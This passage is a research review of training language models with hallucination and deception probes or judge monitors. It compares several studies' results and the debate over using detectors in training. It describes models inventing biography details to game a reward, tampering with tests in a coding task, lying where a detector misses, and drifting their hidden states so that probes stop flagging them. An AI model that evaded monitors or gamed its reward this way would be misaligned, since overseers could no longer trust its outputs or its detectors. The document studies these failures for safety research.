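Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818. Having Gemini grade the same passages would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees, about 90 times as much. The $3,818 excludes the cost of labeling the probes' training data. That labeling took roughly 1.65 million Gemini requests to check the details and grade the passages, which would cost about $58,000 at the same price. With labeling included, the saving for a single training run is closer to sixfold, though later runs can reuse the labels.

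Asking the original Gemma model to grade the passages takes fewer resources than using probes. For each flagged error, Prasad and colleagues used both methods to choose from 256 passages written by the untrained model. Choosing by the probes' scores resolved 34% of the errors, while choosing by Gemma's grades resolved 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's grades made the model hallucinate more.

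### Whether the reward probes still worked

To check for evasion, Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose among the trained model's passages, applying the probes to either that model's hidden states or the frozen copy's. The chosen passage resolved about 55% of the flagged errors in both cases. This shows that the probes could still distinguish better passages from worse ones, but the test compares only rankings, so it would not detect a drift that lowered every score equally.

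Gemini's checks, which use web search, also found fewer errors after training. However, Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, so its checks could repeat some of the probes' mistakes. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by examining more than 500 examples by hand. They conclude that, in this case, learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probes, but accept that more training could change this.

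### A task that rewards invention

Wong and colleagues tested probes in a setting that rewards hallucination. They trained Qwen3-4B to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward was the sum of scores between 0 and 1 for detail (the number of claims, up to 15), correctness (the share of claims supported by a Wikipedia extract) and quality. In the version that encouraged hallucination, detail counted double.

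The model trained with normal weights scored 0.37 for detail, 0.49 for correctness and 0.54 for quality. Under the altered weights, a biography with those scores would earn about 1.8, ignoring a small readability penalty. The model trained on the altered weights earned 2.4 by filling its paragraphs with specific, mostly unsupported claims. Detailed and accurate biographies would have earned more, but the model didn't learn to write them.

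The researchers then added either a probe or a judge model as a monitor. In the simple designs, a flagged biography received a penalty. The improved designs flagged more biographies and included easier subjects in training. The improved probe design also dropped flagged biographies from training instead of penalising them, and the improved judge design used a more capable judge. The average scores over ten runs were:

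| Training | Detail | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Normal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Double weight on detail, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| The same, simple probe | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| The same, improved probe design | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| The same, simple judge | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| The same, improved judge design | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Wong and colleagues count a biography as hallucinated if it scores above 0.70 for detail and below 0.20 for correctness. By this measure, the simple probe penalty did not reduce hallucination. The improved judge design cut the hallucination rate by 86 percentage points, and the improved probe design cut it by 9. The 9-point drop overstates the probe's benefit, because average correctness with this probe design was no higher than without a monitor.

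The probe was trained on the labelled long answers of Obeso and colleagues, not on biographies written by Qwen3-4B. At the threshold used in the improved design, it caught 68% of hallucinated biographies in a held-out set and wrongly flagged 32% of the others. (The paper's text attributes the 68% to the training dataset, but its results table lists it for the held-out biographies.) It caught only about 30% of the hallucinations that emerged as the model was learning to make things up.

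The fall in recall on new errors explains the failure on biographies better than the probe's initial weakness does. The biography probe had an AUROC of 0.68 before training. In a medical task from the same study, where the reward favoured agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, the probe's AUROC was only 0.65, yet the improved design still cut this behaviour by 22 percentage points, nearly as much as the judge did. A test before training could not have revealed the fall in recall.

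The comparison with the judge is also uneven. The simple judge failed too, and the improved judge design used a stronger model, while the improved probe design kept the same probe. Wong and colleagues had fitted another probe to Qwen3-4B's own biographies, with an AUROC of 0.92 on a small test set of 93, but they didn't use it in training. The judge had no reference text and checked answers for signs of gaming the evaluation, so it may have penalised padding rather than falsehood.

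### When hidden states drift

The clearest evidence of drift comes from a programming task in which the model could earn full marks by interfering with the tests instead of solving the problem. Wong and colleagues applied a probe trained on examples of deception to the model's hidden states during training, and penalised the answers it flagged. The model still ended up cheating in most runs. It first exploited errors the probe already made, and its hidden states drifted only after cheating had become common. The drift averaged −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

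The drift was strongest at the layer the probe read. A nearby layer drifted somewhat, a much earlier one didn't, and later layers moved slightly in the opposite direction. A probe at another layer might therefore have kept working.

The researchers also simulated monitors that made errors at random, to separate the effects of accuracy and exploitability. In this task, a successful cheat earns 3.5 points and a penalty subtracts 3, so a monitor that is right 90% of the time reduces the average reward for cheating to 0.8. An honest attempt earns about 1.25 on average, even though the model solves only about a third of the problems. Simulated monitors with accuracies of 70% and 90% suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Real monitors' errors follow patterns that a model can learn.

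Dropping flagged answers from training avoided drift completely. A penalty pushes the model away from whatever raised the probe's score, which can include the hidden states, whereas the model is neither rewarded nor punished for a dropped answer. But the model was still rewarded for cheats the probe missed, so cheating continued in some runs. Even using perfect labels to drop every successful cheat didn't prevent cheating in four of ten runs. Failed attempts at cheating stayed in the training data, as did correct solutions that also interfered with the tests.

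In the biography task, dropping flagged answers worked slightly worse than penalising them. Avoiding drift helps little if the probe misses most of the errors.

A model's hidden states can also drift when it doesn't cheat. In one run, the model never learned to cheat, but a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of its answers at the start. The hidden states still drifted by −0.2, until the probe flagged almost nothing. All of the alarms had been false, so the drift made the probe more accurate on those answers. It is unknown whether the probe would have caught real cheating afterwards.

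### When training with a detector yields honesty

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) investigated when such training works. They defined deception as contradicting information in the prompt, so their task resembles checking an answer against a document. Their dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B helped simulated reviewers choose between the two. The reviewers valued a truthful answer at 1, a lie the probe caught at −1 and a lie it missed at 2.

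If the probe caught a random share r of lies, the average value of lying would be 2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r. This exceeds the value of honesty, which is 1, only if r is below one third. Yet when recall was below about 70%, models trained with reinforcement learning lied in more than 85% of their answers. These models could sample many answers and learn which kinds of lies the probe missed, so its average recall no longer applied to the lies they told.

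Three conditions favoured honesty:

- The probe's recall was high. In one example with a recall of 95%, only 8% of the trained model's answers were lies.
- A strong KL penalty kept the model close to the original. At a recall of about 70%, lying fell towards zero as the penalty grew.
- The model learned from fixed pairs of answers rather than its own attempts. With this method, called direct preference optimization, fewer than 25% of answers were lies at realistic levels of recall.

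These conditions are harder to meet for hallucinations. Cundy and Gleave recommend a recall above 90%, which their probe reached at a false positive rate of about 1%. The best entity probes of Obeso and colleagues reach only 72% recall at a false positive rate of 10%. The KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour, also helped because the original Llama model was mostly honest. It helps less when the original model already hallucinates, because it preserves those errors too.

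Wong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Taufeeque and others that also found both outcomes: some models became honest, and others learned to hide deception from the detector. The two studies differ on what causes drift. Taufeeque and others saw it when training adjusted the model's weights directly through the probe, which shows exactly how to change the hidden states to lower the score. Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty, which gives the model only a number, was enough to cause drift.

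### Why the results differ

In a fourth study, *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for three tasks in answering questions from supplied documents: planning the query, selecting the evidence and writing the answer. The reward for all three is the answer's overlap with a reference minus a hallucination penalty. A small frozen network computes the penalty from the strength of selected attention heads' outputs.

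With Qwen3-8B, 21.2% of this system's answers on RAGTruth contained unsupported claims, compared with 32.0% for the best rival system. The detector was mediocre, with an AUROC of 0.76 on held-out pairs from TruthfulQA, the benchmark it was trained on. Removing the detector lowered F1, which here measures overlap with the reference answers, by 2.6 points on average. But the hallucination rates are for whole systems, so they don't show how much of the reduction came from the detector.

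The main designs differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Hidden states read | Detector's training data | Effect of the rest of the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Frozen original model | The same model's attempts at the same task | Favours readable, specific passages | 58% fewer hallucinations with monitoring |
| Wong and colleagues, biographies | Model in training | Long answers from another dataset | Favours invented detail | Hallucination rate down by 0 to 9 points |
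| Wong and colleagues, programming | Model in training | Examples of deception | Pays for cheating | Drift with penalties, none when dropping answers |
| Cundy and Gleave | Original model | Examples from the same dataset | Favours undetected lies | Honesty or evasion, depending on the conditions |

Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model removes the incentive for drift but does not make training safe. Cundy and Gleave applied their detector to the original model's hidden states, so their trained models evaded it only through the text they wrote.

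Matching the probe's training data to the task helps, within limits. In the programming task, Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on answers from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to cheat. This probe suppressed cheating when they repeated those runs and in seven new runs that used the same problems in a different order. But the hidden states drifted by −0.32 in the new runs and not at all in the repeated ones.

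The detector penalty has to be neither too weak nor too strong. Light penalties did not stop the programming model from cheating, and heavier ones suppressed cheating but caused more drift. At the highest weight, with a penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that the probe did not flag.

The result may depend most on what else the model is rewarded for. Prasad and colleagues gave their model no reason to invent details, so an honest repair was a good way to raise its score. In the other two studies, the reward favoured the behaviour that the detector was supposed to prevent. No study has varied this factor alone, and the models also differ in size. Still, a probe seems more likely to work when it rewards a behaviour the model can learn than when it is used to prevent one that the rest of the reward encourages.

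### Whether detectors should stay out of training

Researchers disagree about whether developers should train on a model's internal states. Those who favour studying the practice argue that some goals are easier to specify using internal states, such as having a model behave well for the right reason and not only because it recognises a test. They add that every reward is an imperfect proxy. Developers already train on a model's visible behaviour, and experiments are needed to determine whether training on internal states is worse.

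Critics mainly reply that hidden states are valuable as a second check on a model. Developers who train a model to behave well can still use a detector left out of training to look for problems that the behaviour conceals. If they train against that detector until it stops flagging problems, the model may have improved or the detector may have stopped working. Critics also expect companies to adopt a method that appears to remove bad behaviour before anyone has shown whether it only hides that behaviour.

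Supporters of the research respond that hidden states can be read in many ways, so training against one probe may leave others working, and a developer may be able to fit a new one afterwards. They also doubt that current tools are reliable enough for auditing that losing them would matter much. But some supporters worry that repeatedly refitting the probe during training could produce hidden states that no probe of the same kind can read.

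The experiments give mixed evidence on whether detectors kept out of training remain reliable. In the programming task, drift was concentrated around one layer, which suggests that other detectors can keep working. But evasion also carried over between judge models. In three runs where Wong and colleagues trained against one judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Keeping a detector out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will still work, especially if it resembles the one used as a reward.

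Prasad and colleagues partly separated the two roles. They used monitoring probes to select which details the model had to reconsider, but did not include these probes' scores in the reward. On answers without inserted corrections, the monitoring probes caught 62% of hallucinated details before training and 61% after.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a held-out detector to check any training of this kind. For hallucinations, people or a search-based checker can do this by verifying a sample of answers against outside evidence, without reading the model's hidden states. If the share of answers the probe flags falls much faster than the verified error rate, the model is learning to avoid being flagged rather than to be accurate.
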